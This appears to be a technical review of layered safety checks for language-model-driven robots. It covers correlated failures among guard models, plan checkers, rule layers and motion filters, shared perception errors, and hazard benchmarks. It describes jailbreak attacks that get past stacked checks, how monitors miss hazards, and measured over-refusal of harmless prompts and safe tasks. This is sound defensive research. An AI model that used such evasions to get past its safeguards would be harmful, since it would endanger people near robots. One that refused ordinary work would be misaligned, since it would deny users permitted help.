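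Suppose an attacker wants a robot to hand a toddler a knife. One wording might get past the instruction check and another past the plan checker. The behavior overlap is complete because both checks fail on the same behavior, but the prompt overlap is zero if neither wording gets past both. The stack breach rate could be high or low, depending on whether an attacker who faces both checks at once can find a third wording that passes both.

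Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gives no evidence that any two of the six checks other than the guard model share a weakness that comes from the checks themselves. For behavior overlap, these six checks had phi values between 0.49 and 0.65 with one another, but when the same attack was run repeatedly on Vicuna with no checks, the successes in any two runs had an average phi of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of checks exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, which is far less than the margin of error. Most of the correlation arose because some behaviors are easier to draw out of the model than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of it.

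Prompt overlap was misleading in a different way. Two of the checks had a phi of exactly 1 over 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them, so both passed on whatever the chat model replied. Four of the seven checks blocked no prompts or almost none, while the guard model blocked 786. A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama-2, one of the detectors blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed the number of successful attacks, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Running the same cases with every check switched off reveals both problems.

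The assembled stack did worse than the separate tests implied. Without the guard model, the attack on Vicuna succeeded for 57% of behaviors, although only 47% got past all six checks when each was tested separately. The best of the six let through 65% when used alone, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of checks, and no pair performed better than its stronger check alone.

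With the guard model included, the breach rate was 2%, close to the 3% for the guard model alone. The guard model's own rate rose to 19% under a different automated attack that used about a thirtieth of the search effort.

Correlated failures are harder to measure when defenses are strong. Llama-2 refuses more readily than Vicuna, and the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviors even with no checks. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but with so few successes, the correlation between repeated undefended runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable to use as a baseline.

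The two studies are compatible on the value of rules, because none of the seven checks was a hand-written rule layer like Yang's. The closest was a simple statistic on the prompt's text, which blocked seven of the 800 shared prompts on Vicuna. That poor result is weak evidence about how well a rule forbidding metal in a microwave would work.

### Refusing harmless requests

A stack can also fail by blocking something harmless, and any one layer can cause this. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each check around Vicuna separately on the same 100 harmless prompts. At least one check caused a refusal for 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single check. It also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts.

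Overlap between checks reduces the number of harmless prompts refused, because two checks that object to the same prompt produce only one refusal. Run separately, the checks refused 60 of the 100 prompts between them, compared with about 81 if their refusals had been independent. Combining the checks eliminated this benefit. The cautionary instruction and the altered copies of the prompt changed the chat model's behavior, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A similar effect is likely in robots wherever one layer changes the next layer's input.

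### What robot studies have measured

Most studies of robot stacks report how much harm falls when all the checks are switched on. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested three checks on robot arms under the direct control of general-purpose models. One check screens the task, another screens each action, and the last screens steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper. All three use the same fast decision model, and they share a written safety policy with the planner. In 276 simulated runs per planner, the harm rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 11% to zero, and for the weaker GPT-6 Luna from 61% to 13%. On a physical arm, four of the five planners tested caused no harm in 13 runs each. (Thirteen clean runs are still compatible with a true harm rate of about one in five.)

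One result from Zhu and colleagues comes close to a conditional miss rate. In simulated tasks that a robot should refuse outright, the task check stopped about half of the unsafe requests. The planners, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused all the others, even though they worked under the same policy as the task check. The researchers also report that, with these two planners, over 99.9% of the actions approved by the later checks were safe. Good planners propose few unsafe actions to begin with, so this figure is not a miss rate. Zhu and colleagues considered it too costly to test the stack with each component removed.

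It matters which component refused, since a new planner may not refuse as well as the old one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails placed in front of language models, found that the guardrail itself made 0%, 45% or 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on the setting, though a results table would describe all three settings identically.

*CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) comes closer to testing overlap, using a simulated warehouse robot. With no checks, 18.3% of the robot's outputs were unsafe. Used alone, a check on the structure of its reasoning left 14.5% unsafe, a check on physical limits left 9.3%, and a check on meaning left 11.2%. If each removed its share independently, all three together would leave about 4.5%. The full system left 2.4%, which suggests that the checks complement one another. However, the structural and physical checks together left 12.7%, more than the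 physical check alone, which should not happen if the checks only remove unsafe outputs. The combined false-alarm rate of 4.6% does not test overlap either, because it comes from a formula that assumes independence.

*LabGuard* (2026) tested the modules of a laboratory robot's safety system on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behavior. All the modules together cut violations from 2.8 per episode to 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the best single module. These averages don't identify which violations two modules would both have missed.

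*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* examined RoboGuard, in which a language model translates safety rules into formal logic for a particular room and a second stage enforces that logic. In two sets of tests, thirteen harmful plans got past RoboGuard, all because of mistakes in the translation. In one case the logic forbade turning the oven off instead of on, so RoboGuard accepted a plan that left the oven running with its door open. The enforcement stage worked correctly but added no protection, because the rule it enforced was wrong. The paper promotes a rival system, but this kind of fault is easy to verify by reading the rule.

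Other robot papers use assumed numbers where measurements are missing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives its three layers success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, based on published results for comparable components, to illustrate how its safety bounds work.

### From commands to movements

The methods of the two software studies transfer to robots more readily than their numbers do. A robot developer can calculate the same joint miss rates and floors, run the same cases with the checks switched off, and separately report questions asked of the user. Two language-model plan checkers would probably overlap about as much as two judges of computer commands, since both kinds read text and draw on similar training, but nobody has confirmed this.

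Yang's result for rules is less safe to apply to robots, because every check in that study read the exact text of the action, whereas a robot's rule layer reads the scene model. Suppose the scene model omits the hazard in 5% of dangerous cases, so the rule layer and the plan checker both miss those, and that they independently miss 13.4% and 10.5% of the rest. The joint miss rate rises from 1.4% to 6.3%, and the stack is worth about one and a half independent layers instead of two. The 5% is hypothetical, but better rules cannot bring the joint miss rate below the share of dangerous cases in which the scene model omits the hazard.

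Timing also complicates the count of what safety checks catch. A robot's surroundings keep changing after its plan has passed a check, whereas a computer command is judged once, before it runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, ran six guardrails, one at a time, on the same simulated household tasks and found that those checking individual actions intervened only after part of the plan had run. An alarm can therefore be counted as a catch even if it comes too late to prevent the harm. For this reason, *RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging a robot's monitors together with the interventions that their alarms trigger.

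A missed unsafe instruction does not always lead to harm. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a guardrail that read only the instruction let 40% of unsafe instructions through, but the hazard occurred in 20%. Part of that gap exists because the robots were too clumsy to carry out the instructions, and better robots will remove that part.

Motion filters fit the framework worst. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) points out that a controller can satisfy all its constraints while carrying out an unsafe goal. In a hypothetical test set, half the cases are collisions and half are kitchen hazards, such as metal in a microwave. The motion filter misses 10% of the collisions and all the kitchen hazards, while the plan checker misses all the collisions and 10% of the kitchen hazards. Each check misses 55% of the cases and both miss 10%, so Yang's formula gives the pair a score of 3.9 layers, although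 only one check can stop any given hazard. For the kitchen hazards alone, the score and the floor are both 2, which correctly shows that the motion filter adds nothing there.

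## What happens when the planner and its checkers share one view of the scene?

In the soup kitchen, the planner, the plan checker, the rule layer and the motion filter all get their facts about the room from one scene model. If that model is wrong, each can work as designed and the robot can still start a fire or scald a child. Adding more checks that use the same model doesn't help, because they would start from the same mistake.

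### Three mistakes in the scene model

The VLM that builds the scene model can leave an object out, label it wrongly, or describe it as it was some time ago. The table follows an example of each through the soup robot. (The instruction check passes all three, because the request itself is harmless.)

| | Metal spoon left out | Clear plastic bowl labeled as glass | Toddler's position out of date |
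|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Plans to microwave the soup | Plans to microwave the soup | Plans a route well away from the toddler |
| Plan checker | Approves: soup can go in a microwave | Approves: glass tolerates heat | Approves: the route is clear |
| Rule layer | Finds no metal in the microwave | Finds no plastic in the microwave | Finds no child near the hot bowl |
| Motion filter | Finds no collision | Finds no collision | Keeps its distance from where the toddler was |
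| Result | Sparks, perhaps a fire | The bowl softens and spills hot soup | The robot carries the hot bowl into the toddler |

The heating skill requires that the microwave contain no metal. If the scene model omits a spoon that is in the microwave, this precondition holds in the model but not in the kitchen. An engineer who examined each check afterward would find no fault in any of them.

The plastic bowl is a realistic example. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a VLM describing a scene may confuse clear plastic with glass, which looks similar but differs in heat resistance.

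A new image would correct the toddler's position, but it would not show the spoon if the rim of the bowl still hid it, and the same VLM might well mislabel the bowl again. How long an outdated position lasts depends on how quickly the robot can rebuild its scene model. Wu and colleagues' own perception software, which makes several VLM calls to describe a simulated kitchen in detail, took 168 seconds per scene on average, long enough for a toddler to cross a kitchen many times.

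### The floor under the joint miss rate

Suppose that a share c of hazardous cases is invisible to every layer. On the remaining cases, the layers miss independently, each at a rate q. All n layers miss every invisible case, and they all miss any other case with probability qⁿ, so:

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If c is 3% and q is 10%, each layer on its own misses 12.7% of hazardous cases (the invisible 3%, plus 10% of the other 97%). The next table shows the effect of adding layers.

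| Layers | Joint miss rate | Prediction from multiplying 12.7% | Share of the cases reaching the last layer that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 97% |

Three layers together miss about 15 times as many hazards as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. The fourth layer is as good as the others, but it catches almost none of the hazards the first three miss, because nearly all of those are hazards that no layer can detect.

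Improving the layers doesn't help much either. If all three halve their miss rate on visible hazards to 5%, the joint miss rate falls only from 3.10% to 3.01%. Halving the share of invisible hazards instead lowers it to 1.6%. A developer with this stack should therefore work on perception before upgrading the plan checker.

The problem is hard to see from the error correlation. Phi between any two of these layers is only 0.21, about half the median of 0.43 that Yang found between language-model judges. The formula also assumes that the layers miss visible hazards independently. If those misses are correlated too, the joint miss rate will be higher than the formula gives.

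The value of c depends on the robot, its camera and the hazards it meets, and published perception scores indicate its size only roughly. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests how well VLMs detect unsafe actions by household robots. In scenes with minor risks, where the visible signs are faint, the visual omission rate was 48.0% for GPT-5.1 and 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B. These figures come from older models and especially difficult scenes, so they are not estimates of c. The benchmark's own system, which separates perception from reasoning, reduced visual omissions to below 0.7% in scenes with more serious risks, so developers may be able to reduce c considerably.

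### A proof about an incomplete kitchen

Formal verification can't remove this floor, because a proof about a plan holds only if the scene model is correct. For example, Wu and colleagues' system, VIRF, pairs a language-model planner with a logical reasoner that uses both general knowledge, such as the fact that pots are metal, and a list of facts about the current kitchen. The reasoner applies each step of the plan to a copy of that list and checks whether anything now meets the definition of a hazard.

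In one example, the planner proposes seven steps for heating a pot in a microwave, and the first six pass. After the seventh, the microwave is on and contains a pot, and pots are metal, so the reasoner rejects the plan and reports the chain of facts behind the rejection. In a similar example with soup, the planner uses such a report to correct its plan and pours the soup into a glass bowl.

In the seven-step example, the camera did not need to detect metal because the reasoner inferred it from the general fact about pots. Background knowledge can therefore fill in a missing property of an object on the list, but if the list omits a spoon, the reasoner has no object to apply that knowledge to.

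The published VIRF procedure declares a plan safe whenever the reasoner finds no hazard, even though VIRF's logic does not assume that an unlisted fact is false. If the list omits a spoon that is in the bowl, the verdict is therefore the same as if the bowl held no spoon.

The main evaluation deliberately avoided this problem. To test reasoning separately from perception, Wu and colleagues gave VIRF a hand-corrected description of each scene. They captured three to five views of the scene, ran their perception software on each, merged the results by computer, and had a human expert fix the remaining errors. When a task involved an object inside a closed container, such as a tomato in a fridge, they added the object's location to the instruction.

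Under these conditions, VIRF achieved 77.3% of its goals across 210 tasks in 28 simulated kitchen layouts, and none of its final plans contained a hazardous action. The same language model planning alone produced hazardous plans 11.9% of the time, but the comparison isn't entirely even because it did not receive the corrected description.

Testing the reasoning separately is sensible, but the 0% does not apply to a robot that must build its own scene model. On 30 simulated scenes, Wu and colleagues' perception software scored 76.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false detections. A version that used a conventional object detector was about twice as fast but scored 35.8%. They chose the slower software because they consider a missed hazard much worse than a false one, and they warn that a single miss could leave the verifier "blind to the hazard".

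### Which mistakes a checker can notice

Wu and colleagues also tested VIRF's response to perception errors by altering the facts in three scenarios. They described a plate in a microwave task as both plastic and metallic, marked the chemical composition of a spray bottle in a cleaning task as unknown, and deleted the knife from a tomato-slicing task. VIRF responded safely in every trial, by asking a question or refusing to go ahead.

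The trial with the deleted knife is weak evidence about missing hazards, because the plan needed the knife. Its absence made the task impossible, which was easy to detect, whereas a missing hazard makes the plan look safer. Wu and colleagues did not report a trial in which they deleted the dangerous object.

| Error in the scene model | Example in the soup kitchen | Can a checker notice it from the scene model alone? |
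|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The bowl is both glass and metal | Yes |
| Property marked as unknown | The bowl's material is unknown | Yes, if a rule depends on it |
| Missing object that the plan needs | No microwave is listed | Yes, because the plan cannot run |
| Missing object that the plan does not need | The spoon is not listed | No |
| Confident wrong label | The plastic bowl is listed as glass | No, unless another fact contradicts it |
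| Outdated position | The toddler is listed beside the sofa | Only if the entry has a time attached |

Developers sometimes instruct a checker to ignore anything outside the scene model. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) instructs its language-model risk checker to reason only from the listed objects and relations, and to classify an action as safe if the hazardous object is not among them. This restriction makes sense because language models can invent hazards, such as an unlisted plastic bag, and block harmless plans. But it also rules out sensible guesses, such as that a bowl of soup might have a spoon in it.

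A plan's description can also omit a hazard even when the scene model is complete. *GARV* (2026) tested a planner called SPINE with the RoboGuard safety system. The map included a construction area, and RoboGuard had correctly derived a rule against entering it. In two of the nine cases that allowed a comparison, the written plan did not mention that the robot's route would cross the area, so RoboGuard approved it. When GARV added the places along the route, RoboGuard rejected the plan under the same rule.

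Confidence scores can reveal some perception errors, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models as safety monitors on 34,912 recorded frames from mobile robots. They warn that a monitor that is wrong and overconfident can miss an unsafe situation. Adding laser distance readings and data on the robot's own movement improved some models' predictions, which is one argument for using separate sensors.

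A robot's record of completed tasks is also a poor guide to how well it sees. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots increasingly degraded images, with changes in lighting, appearance and viewpoint. The robots' accumulated exposure to risk rose sharply before their rate of safe success fully collapsed, so a developer who watched only for failed tasks would notice the problem late.

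Asking a remote person to approve the plan may not help. If they see only the plan and the scene model, they can't see anything the scene model omits. If they see the camera feed, they may notice a spoon that the VLM overlooked, but not one hidden behind the rim of the bowl. They could still ask someone in the kitchen to look.

### A filter guided by the robot's own attention

Some safeguards take their information from inside the model they are meant to restrain. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such motion filter, KNOWS, for robot arms controlled by a VLA. They tested it in simulation with π0.5, a VLA made by Physical Intelligence.

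A filter that prevents collisions must distinguish the object the robot is supposed to touch from the obstacles around it. If it treats a cup as an obstacle, the robot can never pick the cup up. Earlier filters used a separate VLM to sort the scene into targets and obstacles, but this was too slow to repeat while the arm was moving. Park and colleagues found that π0.5 already computes which object is the target. Like other models of its type, it contains many attention heads, small components that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. A few of these heads concentrate on whichever object the arm is about to approach.

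KNOWS works in four stages:

1. At the start of a task, an image-segmentation model outlines every movable object, and the filter uses depth readings to fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around each one.
2. Twenty times a second, the segmentation model finds the objects again and the filter updates their positions.
3. The filter reads one attention head, adds up its attention over recent frames, and exempts the object with the most attention for its size. If no object has a clear lead, it exempts nothing.
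4. The filter changes the VLA's movement command as little as possible to keep the gripper away from all the other objects. If it can't find a safe command, it stops the arm.

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with no filter and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over four sets of tasks.

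| Obstacle | No filter | Exact position, never updated | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The bottom row shows the effect of relying on outdated information, the same mistake that endangers the toddler. The obstacle moved for only a second and a half, but that made a filter with perfect initial information almost useless. In two of the four sets of tasks, the filter did no better than having no filter. KNOWS did slightly worse than this filter when the obstacle stayed still and far better when it moved.

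KNOWS still depends on the VLA, and the collision rates do not isolate the effect of that dependence. If π0.5 misunderstands the instruction and reaches for the wrong object, the attention head will probably point to that object too, and the filter will exempt it from protection. A filter that took its target from the instruction would continue to protect the object.

Another result in the paper makes this concern more serious. Park and colleagues recorded the attention in 80 episodes without using it for control, and found that early attention to the correct object distinguished successful episodes from failed ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They regard this as good news, because a better VLA should give a better filter. It also means that the filter's information tends to be worst when the VLA is failing. The requirement for a clear lead offers some protection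 when attention is scattered, because the filter then treats everything as an obstacle, but none when attention is firmly on the wrong object.

Park and colleagues acknowledge several other causes of collisions. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something. Noisy depth readings can make an ellipsoid too small, and the tracker can confuse two objects when one blocks the view of the other. When the arm itself hides an object, the filter keeps using the object's last known position, which may be out of date. Park and colleagues also describe the filter's distance calculation as a practical margin, not a formal guarantee.

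### Other borrowed views

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a filter that accepts instructions in words, such as "avoid the milk box". It uses π0.5's internal encoding of the camera images, the instruction and the arm's position. A learned component estimates whether the next movement would break the instruction. If so, the filter substitutes a safer movement.

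Tabbara and colleagues also trained versions of the filters that received exact object positions from the simulator, which gives an idea of how much worse the filters perform with the camera-based encoding. In a table-wiping task, the robot hit a forbidden object in 84% of runs without a filter. Separate filters for each object reduced this to 18% with exact positions but only to 58% with the encoding. A single general filter reduced it to 48% with exact positions and 72% with the encoding. In a grasping task, however, the general filter had a collision rate of 46% with either input. They suspect that averaging the encoding into one short summary discards spatial detail.

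Simple purpose-built controllers moved the robot in these tests, so the tests did not measure how often π0.5 and a filter that shares its encoding would fail together. In the block-stacking tasks, however, the filter's own corrections sometimes moved the arm partly or completely out of the main camera's view, which left the filter with incomplete information about the arm's position.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) uses a VLM to set motion limits that depend partly on what the objects are. Before the robot moves, the VLM examines one image with depth information and decides whether to reject the task. It can also list pairs of objects to keep apart, such as a cup that must not pass above a laptop. This improves on ordinary motion filters, which don't account for hazards like spilled drinks. However, the task decision and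 the motion limits both depend on the same VLM and the same initial image, so neither will protect the laptop if the VLM overlooks it.

Sharing a camera can cause the same problem even without a shared model. A low-cost arm may have one fixed camera that feeds both the software that locates objects and a VLM that judges whether an intruder is a person. If the arm blocks the camera's view of a hand, neither can detect it. The VLM also takes longer to answer, so its verdict may describe an earlier moment than the position data. A motion filter can compensate for this delay by widening its safety distance as the verdict ages, but only around an intruder that the camera has detected.

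### Why developers share perception anyway

Speed is the strongest reason for a checker to share the planner's view. KNOWS takes 0.8 milliseconds to read the VLA's attention, because the VLA has already done most of the calculation. The whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control cycle, mostly to find objects and calculate safe movements, so a large separate model would not fit. Every extra camera or model also raises the robot's price and the computing power it needs.

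Sharing one view of the scene also ensures that components refer to the same object in the same way. In the tests of SPINE and RoboGuard, *GARV* found cases in which the planner described an inspection in one format while the safety system expected another, and these produced no usable safety verdict. Wu and colleagues report that a safety rule in their system may not apply if the VLM uses a different word for a material than the rule does. If a planner and its checker built separate scene models, they would also have to match one model's "bowl 1" to the other's "soup dish".

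In the moving-obstacle test, the filter that used the simulator's exact position data was independent of the VLA, but its information was out of date. Its collision rate was 44 percentage points higher than that of the filter that used the VLA's attention. A separate source of information is useful only if it is current enough for the hazard. A slow second check is usually soon enough for a spoon in a bowl, but it may be too late for a toddler, who may move within a second.

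Components can share names and positions without sharing the decision about which objects exist. A plan checker could use the planner's label for the bowl and still add a spoon to the object list if it could detect the spoon independently.

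## Do different language models overlook the same physical hazards?

A complete list of objects helps prevent harm only if the checks can also identify dangerous combinations. If the scene model lists the bowl, the soup and the metal spoon, the plan checker must still flag that the spoon should not go in the microwave. If it misses this hazard, a second language model might miss it too.

A model's answer may not show whether it failed to see a hazard or saw it but didn't recognize the danger. In one *HomeSafe-Bench* clip, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave, where the heat could make it burst. GPT-5.1 described the arm gently placing a plastic container in an empty microwave and judged this "Safe". *HomeSafe-Bench* classifies this as a failure to reason about a visible danger. However, the published excerpts of GPT-5.1's answers never mention that the container was sealed,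 so the model may have missed that detail.

### Telling the two failures apart

Describing hazards in words tests whether a model understands them without requiring it to see them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that tests models on both text and video. AI models turned injury reports from US hospital emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5 scored about 40 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 about 27 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less.

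The written score probably overstates how well the models notice hazards. When a question says that a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, the relevant facts have already been picked out for the model. The question also offers four injuries to choose from, which suggests that something is wrong. A plan checker working from a list of kitchen objects has to identify the hazard without these hints.

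Tests of general vision also suggest that perception is the larger problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. But the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already failed, so the 73% figure does not estimate perception's share of a robot's mistakes.

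*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) excludes questions that a closer look at the image would answer. Its 522 tasks test what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The paper still attributes 53% of failures to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture does not show, and 5% to reasoning. However, its perception category is broad and includes misjudging size and depth.

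A developer can look for the cause of a particular miss by giving the model more help in stages.

| What the model receives | If it first recognizes the hazard here, the likely problem was |
|---|---|
| The camera image and the plan | None |
| The same, plus a correct list of every object | Seeing the object |
| A direct question, such as whether a metal spoon can go in a microwave | Applying knowledge that it has |

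If the model fails even the direct question, it lacks the knowledge. None of the hazard benchmarks described here tests models on the same scenes at all three stages.

### Scores on physical hazards

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks, using AI-generated pictures of robots in homes, workplaces and public places. In 1,092 tasks, the model sees one image and must choose whether the robot should proceed, refuse, ask a question, or proceed with specific precautions. The other 540 tasks show a sequence of images and add two choices, recovering from a failure and calling a human. For full marks, the model must also identify the hazard and propose a workable next step.

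The table shows some of the single-image results. A miss here means telling the robot to simply proceed when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions.

| Model | Full marks | Misses | Safe tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
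| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% | 66.1% | 1.5% |

The large commercial models seldom approved a hazardous task, partly because they tended to restrict tasks in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest hazardous tasks but also restricted three-quarters of the safe ones. Every model had instructions to inspect the objects and their positions, and about three-quarters of the tasks called for some caution.

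These models lost many more marks for deciding what to do about a hazard than for identifying it. In the image sequences that called for precautions, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the wrong kind of response 31% of the time. When it chose correctly, it misidentified the hazard only 7% of the time. When it got both right, the precaution it proposed still failed 20% of the time. A plan checker can therefore recognize that hot soup is dangerous near a toddler and still approve a useless precaution.

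Models do far worse when they have to find the hazards themselves. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a different test from *HomeSafe-Bench*, had models steer an agent around simulated rooms and report any hazards they found. Each of the 1,000 tasks contained one to five hazards, and the agent had at most 20 steps. The main score, F1, penalizes both missed hazards and false reports. A person who tried 50 of the tasks scored 98 out of 100, while the best of the eight models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 34.7.

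All five commercial models missed most objects that could fall, such as a coffee pot at the edge of a refrigerator top, and most dangerous items within a child's reach. None found more than 18% of either type. They differed much more on fire hazards, where Seed-2.0-Pro found 43% and GPT-5.5 only 9%.

Yao and colleagues attribute the missed hazards to weak recognition, but their data show that the models also explored too little. Turning on the spot made up 58% of GPT-5.5's actions, and forbidding it to walk lowered its score by only 2.4 points. It may never have had a clear view of some of the hazards it missed. The test also has few distinct hazards. It combines the same cases in different ways, so its 174 electrical hazards come from five arrangements of objects, and its 305 child-safety hazards from 13.

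### Equal scores, different misses

Two models that each recognize 80% of 1,000 hazards could miss the same 200 or have no misses in common. Their average scores would be the same in either case.

Separate scores for each type of hazard don't settle the matter either. Two models could each miss half of all falling-object hazards, one overlooking objects on shelves and the other objects on refrigerators. But these scores do set limits on the joint miss rate. If the models find shares r1, r2 and so on of the hazards, then:

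joint miss rate ≥ 1 − (r1 + r2 + ...)

The five commercial models found 11.3%, 14.5%, 4.1%, 2.5% and 2.8% of the falling-object hazards. If no two models found the same hazard, together they found 35.2%, which leaves 64.8% that all five missed. Any overlap would raise that share, up to the best model's own miss rate of 85.5%. The table shows the same two limits for each type of hazard in Yao and colleagues' results.

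| Hazard | Found by each model | Missed by all five, at least | Missed by all five, if independent | Missed by all five, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling object | 2.5% to 14.5% | 65% | 69% | 86% |
| Child safety | 0.3% to 17.7% | 58% | 63% | 82% |
| Electric shock | 8.6% to 28.7% | 12% | 37% | 71% |
| Fire | 8.1% to 43.3% | 4% | 32% | 57% |
| Tripping | 20.8% to 57.1% | 0% | 8% | 43% |

For falling objects and child safety, the models must have missed many of the same hazards, and five of them together would still have been a poor safeguard. This would be true even if their errors were uncorrelated, because each model missed so many hazards on its own. For fire and tripping hazards, the range is too wide to show whether the models tend to miss the same ones.

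The scores show that one pair of models, Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.5, did not miss exactly the same hazards. Of every 100 fire hazards, Seed-2.0-Pro must have found at least 34 that GPT-5.5 missed, because 43 minus 9 is 34. Of every 100 tripping hazards, GPT-5.5 must have found at least 17 that Seed-2.0-Pro missed. These figures come from single runs in a simulator, so some of the difference may be due to luck or a different route through the room.

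These ranges could be replaced with measurements if the four hazard papers listed which cases each model missed, but none of them does. The test data for ASIMOV-2.0, *HomeSafeBench* and *HomeSafe-Bench* have been released, so a developer could run several models on the same cases and calculate the joint miss rates.

In a study that was not about hazards, Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures into eleven causes. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. This agreement may come from the tasks rather than from a shared blind spot. For example, when models wrongly answer whether a car fits between two others, most of the errors will come from misjudging size, whichever model answers. The figure also excludes tasks that fewer than five models failed, so it does not measure how often models fail together.

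Hazard tests may also understate how often all models overlook the same hazard, because language models help write the tests. GPT-5.6 expanded the scenarios for Cui and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 screened 3,042 candidate hazards for Yao and colleagues, keeping only the 580 that it judged clearly visible and convincing. Some of the rejected cases may have been real dangers that GPT-5.5 did not recognize. Starting from hospital reports, as Jindal and colleagues did, reduces this problem because the injuries happened whether or not any model would have predicted them.

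### Why models might share gaps

People may leave some hazards out of what they write because they seem too obvious. For example, instructions for reheating soup in a microwave seldom mention taking the metal spoon out first. Models trained on similar text would then all lack the same warning. None of these studies measured how often particular hazards appear in training text, so the evidence is indirect and comes from what happens when researchers add examples.

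Yao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 3,158 inspections of other simulated rooms. Its F1 score rose from 18.7 to 45.3, higher than any commercial model's. The share of fire hazards it found rose from 2% to 51%, but the share of falling-object hazards it found rose only from about 1% to 15%. The training also taught the model to walk around more, so the gains reflect both better knowledge and better searching.

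Jindal and colleagues used only 200 examples to make a Gemini robotics model better than all the major models at obeying physical limits. The examples taught it to list every object in the image and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. Two hundred examples are too few to teach much physics, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned to apply it. If so, a plan checker required to check each object in turn may catch hazards that the same model would otherwise miss.

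Delayed harm is another likely cause, since the spoon is harmless until the microwave starts. In the written ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios, the top models identified the likely injury 92% of the time, but correctly judged how an action would affect the danger only 74% of the time and how severe the injury would be after the action only 66% of the time. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-30B failed to foresee the danger in 45.6% of the clips where it was hidden or had yet to occur. However, the benchmark records only reasoning failures for these clips and only visual failures for the others, so it cannot show which type is more common in either group.

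Models might also overlook hazards that depend on weight or heat, because an ordinary photograph doesn't measure either. In a third part of ASIMOV-2.0, models received a physical limit, such as a maximum load, and had to point to suitable objects in an image. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp for a hand and was not allowed to lift anything that would twist out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers. This is one of the few published cases of several leading models missing the same hazard.

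Questions about grippers were not unusually difficult, although Jindal and colleagues conclude that the gripper's shape and type cause the most errors. These questions made up 23% of the test and accounted for 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's. Heat accounted for 11% of the questions and 11% of GPT-5's violations. The models were poor at physical limits in general and showed no sign of being especially weak on heat.

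Stronger evidence suggests that models share a weakness in judging size and depth. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test built on interactive visual puzzles, attributes 152 of 380 failures by the three strongest models to misjudged depth, size or position, with at least 40 from each model. A typical mistake was ranking the nearest glass as the fullest because it looked largest. When Guo and colleagues let four models re-examine images with software tools, failures from missed visual cues fell from 154 to 110, but one kind of depth error fell only from 102 to 101. A single flat image may not contain the information needed to judge depth or size, so swapping one model for another is unlikely to help a robot judge whether a bowl is too close to the edge of a table.

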